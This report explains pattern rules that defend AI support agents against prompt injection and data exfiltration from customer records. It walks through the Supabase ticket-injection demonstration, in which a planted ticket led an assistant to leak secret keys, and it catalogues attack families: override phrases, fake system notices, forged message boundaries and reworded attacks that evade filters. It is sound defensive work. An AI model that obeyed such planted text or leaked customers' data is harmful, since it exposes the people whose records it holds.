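# Pattern-based defences against prompt injection and bulk data export in AI agents that read customer records

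## How a customer record can give an agent orders

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The attacker writes text that the model will later read and treat as a command. Many businesses now connect language models to their customer databases, and outsiders wrote much of the text in them, including names, delivery notes, complaints and support tickets. A sentence planted in one of those fields can make a support assistant send other customers' data to someone not entitled to it, which security teams call exfiltration. Their usual first defence is a set of pattern rules, fixed tests for known attack wording, for queries that fetch too much and for suspicious data on its way out.

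### The agent and its tools

An LLM agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools. A tool is a function, such as a database query or an email sender, that a programmer has made available to the model. The model can only produce text, so the software around it runs the tools. That software gives the model a prompt with the operator's standing instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. When the model writes a tool call, the software runs it, adds the text that comes back (the tool output) to the prompt, and runs the model again. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of agent for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Their agent reasons about the next step, calls a tool, observes the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or hits a resource limit.

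A retailer with 50,000 customers might give its support agent three tools, which look up a customer, query the database and send a reply. When a customer writes that a parcel is late, the agent looks up the customer, queries the order table, finds the delivery and sends an answer. When it writes the answer, its prompt contains the retailer's instructions, the customer's message, a customer record and a list of orders, all in one run of text. The retailer wrote only the instructions, while the customer wrote the message and, perhaps a year earlier, the stored name, address and note to the courier.

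Summers, Mohammed and Wu (2025), in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*, trace prompt injection in database work to this step, where the agent reads unsanitised text and inserts it into its own prompt. In their example, a merchant hides a command in a product description. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested a digital bank's assistant and found that the command can also arrive in the description line of an incoming transfer.

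### Why the model cannot tell data from instructions

Web developers have faced a similar problem in SQL injection. An attacker types a fragment of a query in SQL, the language programs use to query databases, into a web form. A poorly written program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database runs the whole thing. The well-known fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command and the values separately and the database engine never interprets a value as a command. Escaping, which marks special characters so that they count as plain text, can also work because a well-defined parser processes SQL and applies the same grammar every time. Summers and colleagues point out that a language model has no such parser.

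*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model has no separate channels for data and instructions. It computes a likely next token (a word or fragment of a word) from a single sequence of tokens. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete cure like the one parameterised queries provided for SQL injection. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges induces to act on their behalf. Programmers can normally repair such a program, but David C claims that they cannot fully repair a model and can only reduce how often it fails and how much it can do when it fails.

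Developers try to supply the missing boundary by convention. Chat models receive text in labelled roles, and some laboratories train their models to rank the operator's system message above the user, and the user above tool outputs. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how far this ranking holds. Agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 1,080 scenarios from a guide, and the researchers reviewed them. Each scenario has up to five conflicting instructions, such as five different ways to capitalise the same field name. The researchers kept the wording fixed and varied only each instruction's position, role and label, across 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download).

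The position of an instruction strongly affected whether models followed it. When two conflicting lines were in the same message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the same lines were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%. Every model in the Qwen families usually followed later lines over an operator's policy at the start of the system message. OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy when they took any action. In tasks about choosing a tool or writing a file, all 14 models followed the policy less often when it was in the official system message than when the same words were in a labelled user message, and the gap ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. By a keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that took a side in a two-way conflict flagged the conflict or hedged.

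These were harmless conflicts about formats and file names, and the largest model had 122 billion parameters, so the figures do not give the odds of an attack succeeding against a leading commercial model. They do show that a role label is one of several influences on the model. Two surveys of the field are consistent with this. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice, but cautions that they "do not create a hard security boundary". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and classes most current methods as best-effort heuristics.

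### The Supabase demonstration

In the best-known worked example with a customer database, from July 2025, researchers at the AI security firm General Analysis showed that an outsider's support ticket could make a developer's coding assistant leak private data. The assistant was connected to a database hosted by Supabase, a company that serves application developers. It used Supabase's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect language models to outside tools. Through that server, an assistant can list the tables in a database and run SQL on them. Simon Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* brought the work to wide notice.

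Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, a post by a company that sells access-control software, describes the rights of the three parties with access to the demonstration database. Customers used a public form and could only create their own tickets and messages. Row-level security, a database feature that decides which rows a query may return for each user, enforced that limit. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no rights to sensitive tables. The developer worked through Cursor, a coding assistant, which connected to the database with a role that bypasses row-level security.

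The attacker filed a ticket containing text addressed to the assistant. Later, the developer made a routine request to the assistant for the latest tickets. The assistant read the ticket and treated its text as a command. It then read a private table of integration tokens, the secret keys an application uses to connect to other services, and added the contents to the ticket as a new message. Customers can see their own tickets, so the attacker could read the keys there.

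None of this broke a database permission, as Pomerium notes. A support worker who read the same ticket could not have opened the token table, even if they had followed the ticket's instructions. The assistant could open it because it had the developer's rights while reading a stranger's text.

It was a demonstration on a database that the researchers had prepared, and no company lost data in it. Supabase's reply that September, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), reports no known case of a customer leak through MCP. It also objects that row-level security stays fully enforced, adding that an MCP server may run at a higher privilege, as this one did. Both points are accurate, because the database applied its rules and those rules exempted the role that the assistant used. Anyone who relies on row-level security to contain an agent has to check which role the agent logs in with.

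Supabase's engineers had wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, and had tested the wrapping on weaker models, which are more vulnerable to injection. They had also experimented with language-model classifiers to detect dangerous content. Supabase wrote that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it". Its main advice was never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live database with real customers in it, and to use development copies or anonymised data instead. It also advised developers to keep manual approval of tool calls switched on, but conceded that people who must approve every call get tired of reading them.

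Supabase's current documentation is less absolute. It now accepts connecting to a production project when the task needs production evidence, as long as the developer limits the agent to that project, gives it read-only access and uses the narrowest query that will answer the question. On the same page, Supabase still describes the poisoned ticket as an ongoing risk and calls the wrapping "not foolproof". The server can also request confirmation when it detects destructive SQL, but Supabase says this check may miss some operations and doesn't guarantee security. Supabase tells developers not to give the server to their customers, because it runs with the developer's permissions. The retailer's support agent answers customers, so a connection with those permissions is the wrong starting point for it.

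Interest in such attacks has since spread beyond researchers. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for them. A month later, Poireault (2026) described weaknesses that exposed customer data through Salesforce's agents in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*.

### Three conditions for theft

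A few weeks before the Supabase demonstration, Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent. The agent can access private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text an attacker could have written), and it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out. In the demonstration, the assistant could read the token table, read the ticket, and write a message back into the ticket. Willison notes that most attacks of this type depend on a user who has combined several tools, whereas the Supabase server supplied all three capabilities by itself.

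The list is useful because an attacker needs every item on it, so removing any one stops the attack. Read-only mode is an example. According to Supabase, it runs each query as a database user who cannot write, and it disables the other tools that make changes. An assistant in that mode could still have read the ticket and the token table, but it could not have put the keys into the ticket. Willison still considers the risk of a read-only connection enormous. The private data remains within reach, and the agent may have other ways to send it out, such as an email tool or anything that loads a web address or shows the user a link. Willison observes that when vendors fixed earlier flaws of this type in their own products, they usually blocked the route by which data got out and left the model as susceptible as before.

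A support agent is of no use to the retailer unless it can see customer records, read what customers write and send replies, so none of the three conditions can be removed. The retailer can only narrow each capability by giving the agent access to fewer records, doing some inspection of what comes in, and controlling more tightly where replies go and what they contain.

### Three failures that need different checks

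An agent can mishandle customer records even without a hidden command, and a check that catches one kind of failure can miss another.

An injected instruction is text written by an outsider that the model treats as a command. Here, the text is usually in a field of a record. The instruction need not lead to theft. Summers and colleagues, for example, imagine a malicious merchant who wants the agent to delete a table. A check for this failure has to examine text or limit what the agent can do after reading it.

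A bulk export is the retrieval of many customers' records at once or over a short period. An injected instruction can cause one, but so can a badly written query or an employee's request. Baek and colleagues ran three agents through 12 routine tasks, several of them in customer service, with no attacker involved. No agent handled all of the tasks both correctly and safely, and the types of leak they catalogue include excessive database queries. The check for bulk export should therefore be on the number of records retrieved, because an excessive query affects customers the same way whether or not an attacker caused it.

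The remaining failure is disclosing one customer's record to another. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) describes a support agent that loads one customer's balance and later mentions it to another customer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, measured a similar failure. They took 87 tasks from a standard test of retail support agents and, for each requester, added a second customer with the same name and zip code. The test's lookup tool returns the first match without indicating that there are others. When that match was the wrong person, 13 agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed some of the other customer's data to the requester in over 90%. Two of the newest models, which ran a smaller set of the tasks, still changed the wrong account in about one conversation in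 five.

Zhao and colleagues tried several repairs to the lookup. Returning every match made silent errors much rarer, but the agents then read both profiles and still leaked the other customer's details in roughly a third of conversations. When addresses were partly masked, agents leaked the remaining street names by reading them aloud to find out which customer they were dealing with. The repair that worked was a server check that returned no account until the user supplied a street that matched one. By design, it prevents both silent errors and leaks when the user is honest and knows the street, and the agents completed as many tasks as they had when there was only one customer to find. The check also returns the account to anyone else who knows the street, so the retailer would still have to verify who is asking. The doubles were artificial, and the experiment does not show how often such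 matches would occur among 50,000 real customers.

No rule about wording would have fired in those conversations, because nobody had written anything hostile. A volume limit would not have helped either, because the agent fetched only one record, as it does in a normal conversation.

### Pattern rules and where they sit

A pattern rule is a fixed test on text or on a query. It may be a list of keywords, a numerical threshold such as a maximum number of rows, or a regular expression, which is a formula describing a set of strings, such as all those in the format of an email address. The same input always gives the same result, which no one can guarantee with a language model.

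Many rules are lists. A denylist blocks the things it lists and allows everything else, while an allowlist blocks everything except what it lists. The retailer might keep a denylist of phrases common in attacks and an allowlist of the tables its agent may query. Anything the list's writer didn't anticipate will get past a denylist. An allowlist will stop it, but will also block any legitimate business that the writer forgot. David C is particularly wary of denylists for attack phrases, because an attacker can reword a command in endless ways.

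Two figures describe how well a check performs. The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that it flags. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags. If the retailer's rule flags 150 of 200 test attacks and 30 of 10,000 genuine tickets, its detection rate is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 0.3%. Both figures are needed to judge a rule, because one that flags everything detects every attack but also flags every harmless item.

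A check with a high detection rate can still fail, because attackers can try again and customers may open as many tickets as they like. Willison is "deeply suspicious" of products that advertise catching 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade in web security. If a check stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker needs fourteen attempts for a better than even chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each failure may need fewer.

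The retailer can place its checks at four points along the path from a customer's message to the agent's reply:

- At the incoming text, before the model reads a message, a ticket or a field of a record, a rule can look for wording that resembles a command. In the Supabase demonstration this was the body of the ticket.
- At the query, before the database runs it, a rule can test which tables it names, whether it concerns one customer, and how many rows it may return. The read of the token table would have stood out here as a table that had nothing to do with support tickets. It would not have stood out by its size.
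- At the result, after the database has answered and before the model sees the answer, a rule can count the records that actually came back and compare their owners with the customer in the conversation. The street check belongs at this point, inside the lookup tool.
- At the outgoing data, before a reply leaves, a rule can look at the destination and search the content for secret keys or other customers' details. The exit in the demonstration was a write to the database, so a check on email alone would have missed it.

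A record returned by the lookup tool is both a result and incoming text, so the retailer needs to check whose record it is and what somebody typed into its fields. If the retailer runs its wording rules only on new tickets, the agent will still read last year's courier note unchecked.

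## Writing rules that block injected instructions

A filter for injected instructions takes a piece of text and returns a verdict, usually pass, flag or block. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) built a filter from five regular expressions as a simple baseline for comparison with eleven trained detectors. They work for Ivo AI, which uses language models to review contracts. prompt-shield's *Self-learning prompt injection detection engine for LLM applications* describes a more elaborate filter, an open-source library that runs 33 detectors on each text and combines their results into a score.

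### From text to verdict

Heimann and colleagues cut each contract into chunks of 512 tokens, a few hundred words, and test every chunk against all five expressions. A single match flags both the chunk and the whole contract. They wrote the expressions from published attack vocabulary before running them on any contract, so they could not fit them to the test documents. The retailer could build the same filter in an afternoon, and its staff could always see which expression had matched which words. The drawback is that the filter has no adjustable threshold, so making it less strict requires rewriting or deleting an expression.

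prompt-shield starts by normalising the text, because the same word can reach a computer in many forms. Version 0.5.0 converts variant characters to a standard form, strips invisible ones, replaces Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, and shortens runs of spaces. It also finds and decodes stretches in encodings such as base64, which writes arbitrary data as ordinary letters and digits, so that the rules can test the plain text. The five expressions do far less of this. They ignore capitals and accept any amount of white space between words. If the retailer normalises, it should test a copy and leave the stored text alone, since replacing Cyrillic letters would garble a Bulgarian customer's name.

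Next, each detector tests the text. Most are pattern rules, though one is a trained classifier. Every detector has a severity label, from low to critical, and reports a confidence between 0 and 1 when it fires. The labels do not enter the score. The formula that prompt-shield publishes uses only the confidences:

risk score = the smaller of 1 and [highest confidence + 0.05 × (number of detectors that fired − 1)]

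The default threshold for blocking a text is 0.7. A single detector that fires at 0.65 doesn't block the text, but three that fire at 0.65 give a combined score of 0.75, which does. The rule-writer can therefore include weak signals that would cause too many false alarms if each could block a text by itself.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), a paper from the same project, criticises this formula for ignoring how reliable each detector has been and for counting related signals twice. In the project's own examples, a one-line request sets off both the detector for extracting the system prompt and the detector for leaking it, so the same words raise the score twice. Munirathinam proposes weighting each detector by its past accuracy, which would require a history of scans that people have labelled as right or wrong. Until the retailer has that history, it could let only one detector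 from each group that looks for similar wording add to the score.

The score does not fully determine the verdict either. In the published examples, prompt-shield blocks several messages that score 0.80 but only flags another with the same score. Its wrappers for commercial models also have a monitor mode, which logs a warning and lets the message through whatever the score.

One of the detectors matches text more loosely than a regular expression does. It compares the text to 187 stored attack phrases with an algorithm that biologists use to find related stretches in two molecular sequences. A matching word adds 3 points, a listed synonym adds 2, and a mismatched or extra word subtracts 1. The detector flags the text when the total, adjusted for length, exceeds 0.6.

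That tolerance also makes the detector match some harmless sentences. Munirathinam reports that a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration can trigger it. The project's page lists a request for furniture assembly instructions as one that doesn't, although both requests open with the same five words. A furniture shop would have to run the detector on its own tickets to find out whether its customers' requests trigger it.

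### What the rules look for

All five of Heimann and colleagues' expressions target commands to ignore earlier instructions. Such a rule usually combines a verb like "ignore" or "disregard" with a word like "previous" or "earlier". Customers use similar wording when they ask staff to disregard an earlier email because the parcel has arrived.

Another family of injections falsely claims system authority by posing as a notice from the operator, an administrator or an earlier stage of processing. For example, one test text that Heimann and colleagues planted in contracts states that a previous check has already settled the answer. A rule can match official-sounding labels that appear together with a claim or command. A job title alone should not trigger the rule, since some customers really are system administrators.

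Some attackers forge message boundaries. The software around a model marks where a record ends and the next message begins, and the attacker imitates those marks so that the text after them appears to come from the operator. The rule-writer can list the marks that the retailer's software and the common model formats use. Customers of a furniture shop have almost no reason to type them, so a strict rule would cause few false alarms. The same rule would cause too many at a software company, whose customers paste code and log files into tickets.

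The last family consists of requests to send data to an address. Neither a verb such as "send" nor a web or email address is suspicious alone, so the rule has to require both, close together. YARA, a rule format popular with security teams, suits this because each rule lists strings and a Boolean expression specifying which of them must occur. NVIDIA's *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails* uses YARA rules on model output and recommends them as easy to audit. The rule will still match messages from customers who want an invoice emailed to their office, so in a support desk it works better as one signal in a score than as grounds for blocking.

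Heimann and colleagues also tested texts that contain no commands. These state, for example, that lawyers for both parties have already approved a clause, and leave the model to draw the conclusion. A rule that looks for commands misses such texts, and a rule that looks for plain statements of fact would flag most of the retailer's tickets.

### Screening what the tools return

The planted text in the Supabase demonstration was in a tool result, so a filter on the user's messages would have missed the attack. The users of the retailer's agent are customers, so their messages need screening as well as the tool results. prompt-shield calls tool results "the most dangerous attack surface" of an agent and scans them separately from the user's input.

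Munirathinam calls a check at this point a tool-result boundary gate, and counts four other research systems that arrived at the same idea independently between April and July 2026. The gate is ordinary code between the tool and the model. When the lookup tool returns a customer record, the gate intercepts it before the software adds it to the prompt. It runs the detectors, assigns any match to a family of attack, and applies the operator's policy for that family or tool. The policy may be to block the output, pass it with a flag, or pass it inside quotation marks or similar delimiters. Because the gate is separate from the model, staff can test and audit it without running the model.

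The gate also has drawbacks. It delays every tool call, and Munirathinam warns that its false alarms are hard to notice because they silently make the agent less useful. The agent answers as though the missing text had never existed.

A small coding error can let injected instructions through the gate. The sample code on prompt-shield's page uses the cleaned text if there is any and the original otherwise. Python treats an empty string as false, so if cleaning removed everything, the code would pass the original text to the model. The retailer's programmers should test for a block explicitly and return a fixed notice in place of the blocked text.

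Developers also have to decide where to put the code. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, found three separate versions of the rate limiter and three different ways of checking file paths in ZeroClaw, an open-source agent framework. Developers who fix one version may never fix the others. Copies of an injection filter in every tool would probably diverge in the same way. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* instead describes putting the rules in a gateway that handles the agent's tool calls, so that developers define them once.

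Yu's design scans the input just before each call to the model, after checks on who is asking and what the agent may access. This also means the scan only has to be maintained in one place. But if it covers the whole prompt, it includes the operator's standing instructions, which may contain a warning not to obey commands in records. That warning could trigger the rules that look for such commands. Scanning each tool output and user message as it arrives avoids this problem.

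### Tighter rules for each field

A record still has separate fields at the gate, but loses them in the prompt. The gate is therefore a good place to apply a different test to each field. For many fields, the test doesn't need to describe attacks. For example, limiting a postcode to ten characters leaves too little room for an injected command, however the attacker words it.

ai-tool-guard's *Guards* documents this kind of check for the values an agent passes to a tool. The developer names a field and describes its permitted form, and the library rejects the call if the value does not fit. The retailer needs the same test in the other direction, on values that come back. It might set these rules:

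| Field | What the gate accepts | If the value fails |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode | Letters, digits, spaces and hyphens, up to 10 characters | Leave it out and mark it invalid |
| Order status | One of the shop's own status words | Leave it out and alert staff |
| Name | Up to 60 characters, with no web address or message marker | Give the agent the account number instead |
| Courier note | Up to 200 characters, no web address, no match with a wording rule | Leave the note out |
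| Ticket text | No match with a wording rule | Hold the ticket for a member of staff |

An invalid order status should trigger an alert because customers can't write to that field, so something has gone wrong in the retailer's own systems. Names need a looser test than postcodes because they come in many scripts and some are company names.

A single rule set for all text is easier to maintain, and nobody has to remember to write a test when a programmer adds a column, but it applies the same strictness to every field. Rules loose enough for complaints are needlessly loose for postcodes, and a ban on web addresses that would do no harm in a courier note would block many genuine tickets. Writing separate rules for each field seems worth the extra work for a customer table, which may have twenty columns that seldom change. Field rules do little for the ticket text, where customers must be free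 to write what they like.

Some products vary strictness by tool instead. An example in ai-tool-guard's documentation uses a lower threshold than the default to deny suspicious input to a tool that accepts raw text from the public, but only logs such input to internal tools. The retailer should be careful with that distinction, because its customer lookup is an internal tool that returns courier notes from the public. Strictness should depend on who could have written the text, which differs from field to field within one record.

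### A harmless ticket that trips a rule

A customer might write, "The assembly steps in the box do not follow the original leaflet. I have built the wardrobe twice and the doors still won't close. Please send me the right instructions." One of the five expressions is meant to match orders not to follow original or earlier instructions. It matches "do not follow the original" in this message, so the filter flags the ticket.

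With a scored filter, the retailer could give that expression a confidence of 0.65. The ticket would then pass unless it also matched another rule, but an attack that matched only that expression would pass too. If the filter catches the ticket, the effect on the customer depends on the action the retailer has chosen.

**Dropping the text** is safest for the database. NVIDIA recommends rejection for production systems, but its rules check model output, which the model can regenerate, whereas only the customer can supply the complaint. If the website shows an error, the customer has to rephrase the complaint without knowing which words were at fault. If the gate drops the ticket silently, the agent may reply that it can find no complaint. Dropping the whole tool output is worse because it also removes the customer's name and orders every time the agent fetches that ticket.

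**Removing the passage** keeps more of the message. If the gate cuts only the matched words, the agent sees "The assembly steps in the box leaflet", followed by the rest of the complaint. It would still see a request for instructions, but not that the printed ones are wrong, and might send the same sheet again. In a real injection, a rule matches only a few telltale words, so the rest of the command stays in the text. PromptShield, a different product with a similar name, blocks the prompt instead of masking the injection because, according to its documentation, a user's prompt is of no use once a placeholder has replaced the attack. That reasoning fits a ticket, which is a single piece of text, but not a record with twenty fields, where the gate can leave out the whole courier note and the agent can still find the order.

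**Labelling the text** has almost no effect on the customer. By default, Sentinel Inject, a small open-source filter, wraps suspicious content in a warning and passes it on. It can also redact the content, block it, or disable the special syntax while keeping the words readable. Like Supabase's wrapping, a label protects the retailer only if the model follows it.

**Asking a person** can delay the reply to the customer. A member of staff will see at once that the ticket is about a wardrobe, but a ticket that arrives on Friday evening may wait until Monday. For contracts, Heimann and colleagues recommend that the filter alert a lawyer, who makes the decision. They caution that frequent false alarms wear out the people who read the alerts. If a rule flags 30 of 10,000 genuine tickets, a support desk can manage the extra reading. If it flagged 300, staff would soon be approving them unread.

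Unlike holding a ticket, merely logging it lets the agent carry on, so the data may be gone before anyone looks at the alert. The log is still worth keeping because records of inputs and outputs let investigators reconstruct an incident, according to *Input threats*, guidance from the non-profit security foundation OWASP. When staff clear a ticket, the software should store that decision with the exact text, so that the next lookup does not hold the ticket again but any later edit triggers a new scan.

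It makes sense for the retailer to hold suspicious new tickets for staff and to leave suspicious notes out of stored records. The wardrobe customer then waits, but gets an answer to the actual complaint. When a customer's courier note trips a rule, the agent reads the record without that note, which it seldom needs.

Products that assign scores allow finer grading. llmshieldr, a package for the R programming language, redacts at scores of 0.4 and above and blocks at 0.75 and above. These thresholds do not carry over between products. Cloudflare, a web security company, scores prompts from 1 to 99, with low scores for likely attacks, and customers write the rules that determine the action. A threshold copied there from a filter whose scores rise with risk would let attacks through and block ordinary messages.

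The retailer also needs a policy for when the filter stops working. Merge, a software company that offers injection screening, lets requests through unscreened by default, while PromptShield recommends blocking them. Letting requests through keeps customer support running but leaves the agent unprotected, and blocking them stops every customer's conversation. A retailer with human staff can send new tickets to them until the filter works again.

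The retailer can run each rule in a report-only mode before letting it block requests. Merge's alert mode records each score beside the blocking threshold and shows what blocking would have done, while the request proceeds. A few weeks in this mode would reveal the wardrobe ticket and others like it before they affect a customer. The rule also stops no attacks during the trial, so the trial belongs on a system where staff still answer the tickets or where the agent cannot yet reach real records.

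## Measuring what the instruction rules catch and miss

Munirathinam, who wrote prompt-shield, has run its rules against several public collections of attacks and published the scripts and results. For the largest test, Munirathinam switched off the library's trained classifier, its synonym matcher, which looks for near matches to stored attack phrases, and a detector that looks for sudden changes in writing style. The remaining pattern rules scanned 8,276 attack texts and caught 5,218, or 63%. Munirathinam had not used any of these texts to design or tune the rules.

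The texts came from three sources. Munirathinam built 200 attacks from templates that Liu and colleagues published in 2024, and the rules caught 64.0% of them. The rules caught 55.2% of the 5,968 attacks from Garak, NVIDIA's scanner for weaknesses in language models. InjecAgent, also from 2024, contains 2,108 malicious tool outputs of the kind an agent would read during a task, and the rules caught 85.2% of them.

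The type of attack explains these differences better. The rules caught about 92% of explicit overrides, which order the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and about 99% of requests to reveal data or send it somewhere. They caught an average of about 37% of instructions that read like ordinary tasks, with rates for individual groups ranging from 12% to 75%. They caught none of the 512 Garak texts that disguise a request for toxic writing as a translation job. Munirathinam thinks a filter on the model's output should catch these. Without them, the Garak figure would be 60%.

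### Rules match wording, whatever the purpose

Liu and colleagues' templates isolate the effect of wording fairly well because they vary it while keeping the attacker's aim the same. Munirathinam combined eight harmless texts with five injected tasks and put each of the 40 combinations into five templates. Two of the templates order the model to ignore what came before, and the rules caught all 40 attacks in each. The other three add the task without any such order, and prompt-shield reports 16 catches out of 40 for each. Getting exactly 16 each time suggests that two of the five tasks happened to contain words that matched the rules and the other three did not.

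The same thing happened with InjecAgent's tool outputs. Among attacks that try to make the agent directly harm its user, the rules caught all 510 that began with an override, but only 198 of the 510 (38.8%) without one. Half of the whole collection carries such an override, which raises the overall catch rate to 85.2%. The rules caught 70% of the other half.

A pattern rule can't take into account who wrote the text, whose record it is in or what the agent will do next. An account holder's routine request to email an order history may have the same wording as one that a stranger has planted in someone else's record to steal the data. The rule-writer can only target words that attackers use and customers mostly don't. Such words are common in override commands, which have to mention instructions, prompts or earlier messages, but not in injected requests that look like ordinary tasks.

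Requests for data are easier to catch because they usually have to name a destination or an identifier, but the 99% detection rate is unlikely to hold for a customer table. The catches are credited to three prompt-shield detectors, which look for exfiltration phrasing, web addresses, and personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers. Nearly every record that the retailer's lookup tool returns contains an email address and a phone number, so the retailer would have to switch off the personal-data detector for tool outputs. Munirathinam does not report how much detection would remain without it. Some of Garak's exfiltration attacks are set inside domain-registration entries, which often list contact details too, so the detector may have been reacting to the harmless part of the text. Neither collection came with clean tool outputs that would show whether it was.

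### From 98% to 2% with the same rules

In a separate set of tests, Munirathinam ran an earlier version's 26 detectors, again without the trained classifier, on other public collections. The results vary even more:

| Collection | Attacks caught | Harmless items flagged | What is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject | 978 of 1,000 (97.8%) | It has none | Attacks on an email assistant, mostly direct overrides |
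| deepset | 1 of 60 (1.7%) | 0 of 56 | Mostly reworded attacks that avoid the stock phrases |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 (48.6%) | 11 of 97 (11.3%) | Tasks for agents with tools, both hostile and ordinary |
| NotInject | It has none | 3 of 339 (0.9%) | Harmless prompts that use words common in attacks |

LLMail-Inject consists of entries to a Microsoft challenge, and most entrants used the phrasing that the rules target. Munirathinam considers the collection a poor measure of improvements to the rules because they already miss so few of its attacks. The sample has no harmless emails, so a rule that flagged every email would have scored 100%.

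The deepset attacks have similar aims but use different vocabulary, and the rules caught only 1 of the 60. Adding the synonym matcher, which was designed for this problem, raised that to 14, with no false alarms on deepset's harmless items. On NotInject, however, it raised false alarms from 3 to 13.

AgentDojo is the closest of the four to the retailer's situation, because its tasks are for agents that use tools. It also has the worst combination of misses and false alarms, probably because its harmless and hostile items both contain instructions to an agent, with similar verbs and objects. Munirathinam gives that explanation for a related collection, AgentHarm, in which the rules flagged 56 of 176 harmless requests because the requests paired ordinary verbs with administrative nouns. A false-alarm rate of 11.3% would hold up 1,130 of every 10,000 tickets.

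These tests also define detection generously. Munirathinam counts an attack as detected if the library blocks it, flags it or gives it a risk score of at least 0.5, but the default threshold for blocking is 0.7. A retailer that lets flagged texts through would stop fewer attacks than the table shows as detected.

The library's author ran all of these tests, so the results call for some caution, although an author trying to promote the library would be unlikely to publish the deepset result. Munirathinam also shows how much a home-made test can overstate a detector's performance. The rules and the writing-style detector together scored perfectly on 80 synthetic documents that Munirathinam had built with the detectors in mind. Munirathinam then generated 50 business documents, 30 of which contained attacks worded in the same tone as the surrounding text. The writing-style detector alone caught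 none of the 30.

The rules, the synonym matcher and the writing-style detector together caught 22 of those 30 attacks and flagged 2 of the 20 clean documents. They caught all 18 that asked for data, tried to change the model's role or misused a tool, but only 4 of the 12 that tried to override instructions or extract the system prompt. They therefore missed none of the politely worded exfiltration requests in this sample, but the sample is small and its 30 attacks came from only eight templates.

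A different product scored much lower in an outside test. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) tested a Cisco scanner, which applies YARA rules to the descriptions of an agent's tools, on 731 attack sessions. The scanner caught 116 of them, or 16%. It missed some attacks because its rules required exact phrases from published attacks, and the test attacks worded the same demands differently. It missed others because 52 of the 82 malicious tool servers in the test changed only their behaviour and not their descriptions, so the rules had no text to match. The attacks came from the same project as a rival detector in the comparison, and they concern tool descriptions instead of customer records. But deepset found the same failure on reworded attacks in prompt-shield.

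### Five expressions on contracts

Heimann and colleagues had no product to promote when they tested their five expressions. For the main test, they wrote nine attack texts that try to direct an automated contract reviewer and planted each in 60 contracts from each of two collections. The expressions caught two of the nine (a 22.2% detection rate), both direct overrides. The seven attacks the expressions missed include a false system message, a forged message boundary, and instructions that imitate contract clauses or a note between lawyers.

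Among contracts with nothing planted in them, the expressions flagged only two of the 683 in Ivo AI's own collection (0.29%) and none of the 510 in a public collection. None of the study's eleven trained detectors beat the expressions on both detection and false alarms, though language models acting as judges did far better than either the expressions or the detectors.

How far these results apply to customer records is a matter of judgement. Outsiders write both the contracts and the customer text, and much of what they write legitimately tells people what to do. But a typical contract in the study is more than 6,300 tokens long, while a courier note is a sentence or two and InjecAgent's tool outputs have a median of about 20 tokens. A rule has fewer chances to match a short text by accident. However, lawyers seldom write to one another in wording that the five expressions match, while customers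 do ask shops to ignore an earlier message. The retailer should expect a low false-alarm rate on stored names and notes, and should measure the rate on its own tickets.

The detection rate carries over less well to agents that read customer records, because all nine attacks were meant to change the answer to a question about the contract, and none was meant to make the model send data anywhere. The sample is also very small, and one more match would have raised the rate to 33%. The safer conclusion is that rules written from published attack vocabulary caught the textbook type of attack and missed the versions adapted to the documents.

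### One rate for a mixture of attacks

Suppose that 80% of the attacks on the retailer read like ordinary tasks and the other 20% are explicit overrides. With prompt-shield's detection rates of 37% and 92%, the overall rate would be

0.80 × 37% + 0.20 × 92% = 29.6% + 18.4% = 48%.

If the proportions were reversed, the same rules would catch 81% instead of 48%. A vendor could therefore raise its advertised rate by testing on more overrides, without improving the rules. A buyer needs to ask for the rate on each type of attack and how many attacks of that type were tested.

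Nobody knows what mixture of attacks the retailer will face. The largest count of real injected instructions comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-facing servers for 3,963 known attack phrases. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions, 99% of which were direct attempts to override the model's task. Rules would look very effective against a similar mixture, but a search for known phrases was unlikely to find instructions worded as ordinary tasks.

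The sample also contains few attempts at theft. Only 13 of the 15,387 instructions asked for a system prompt or other secrets, and the researchers found that these mainly targeted customer-support agents. Many of the others came from website owners trying to keep AI crawlers away from their pages or to expose automated visitors.

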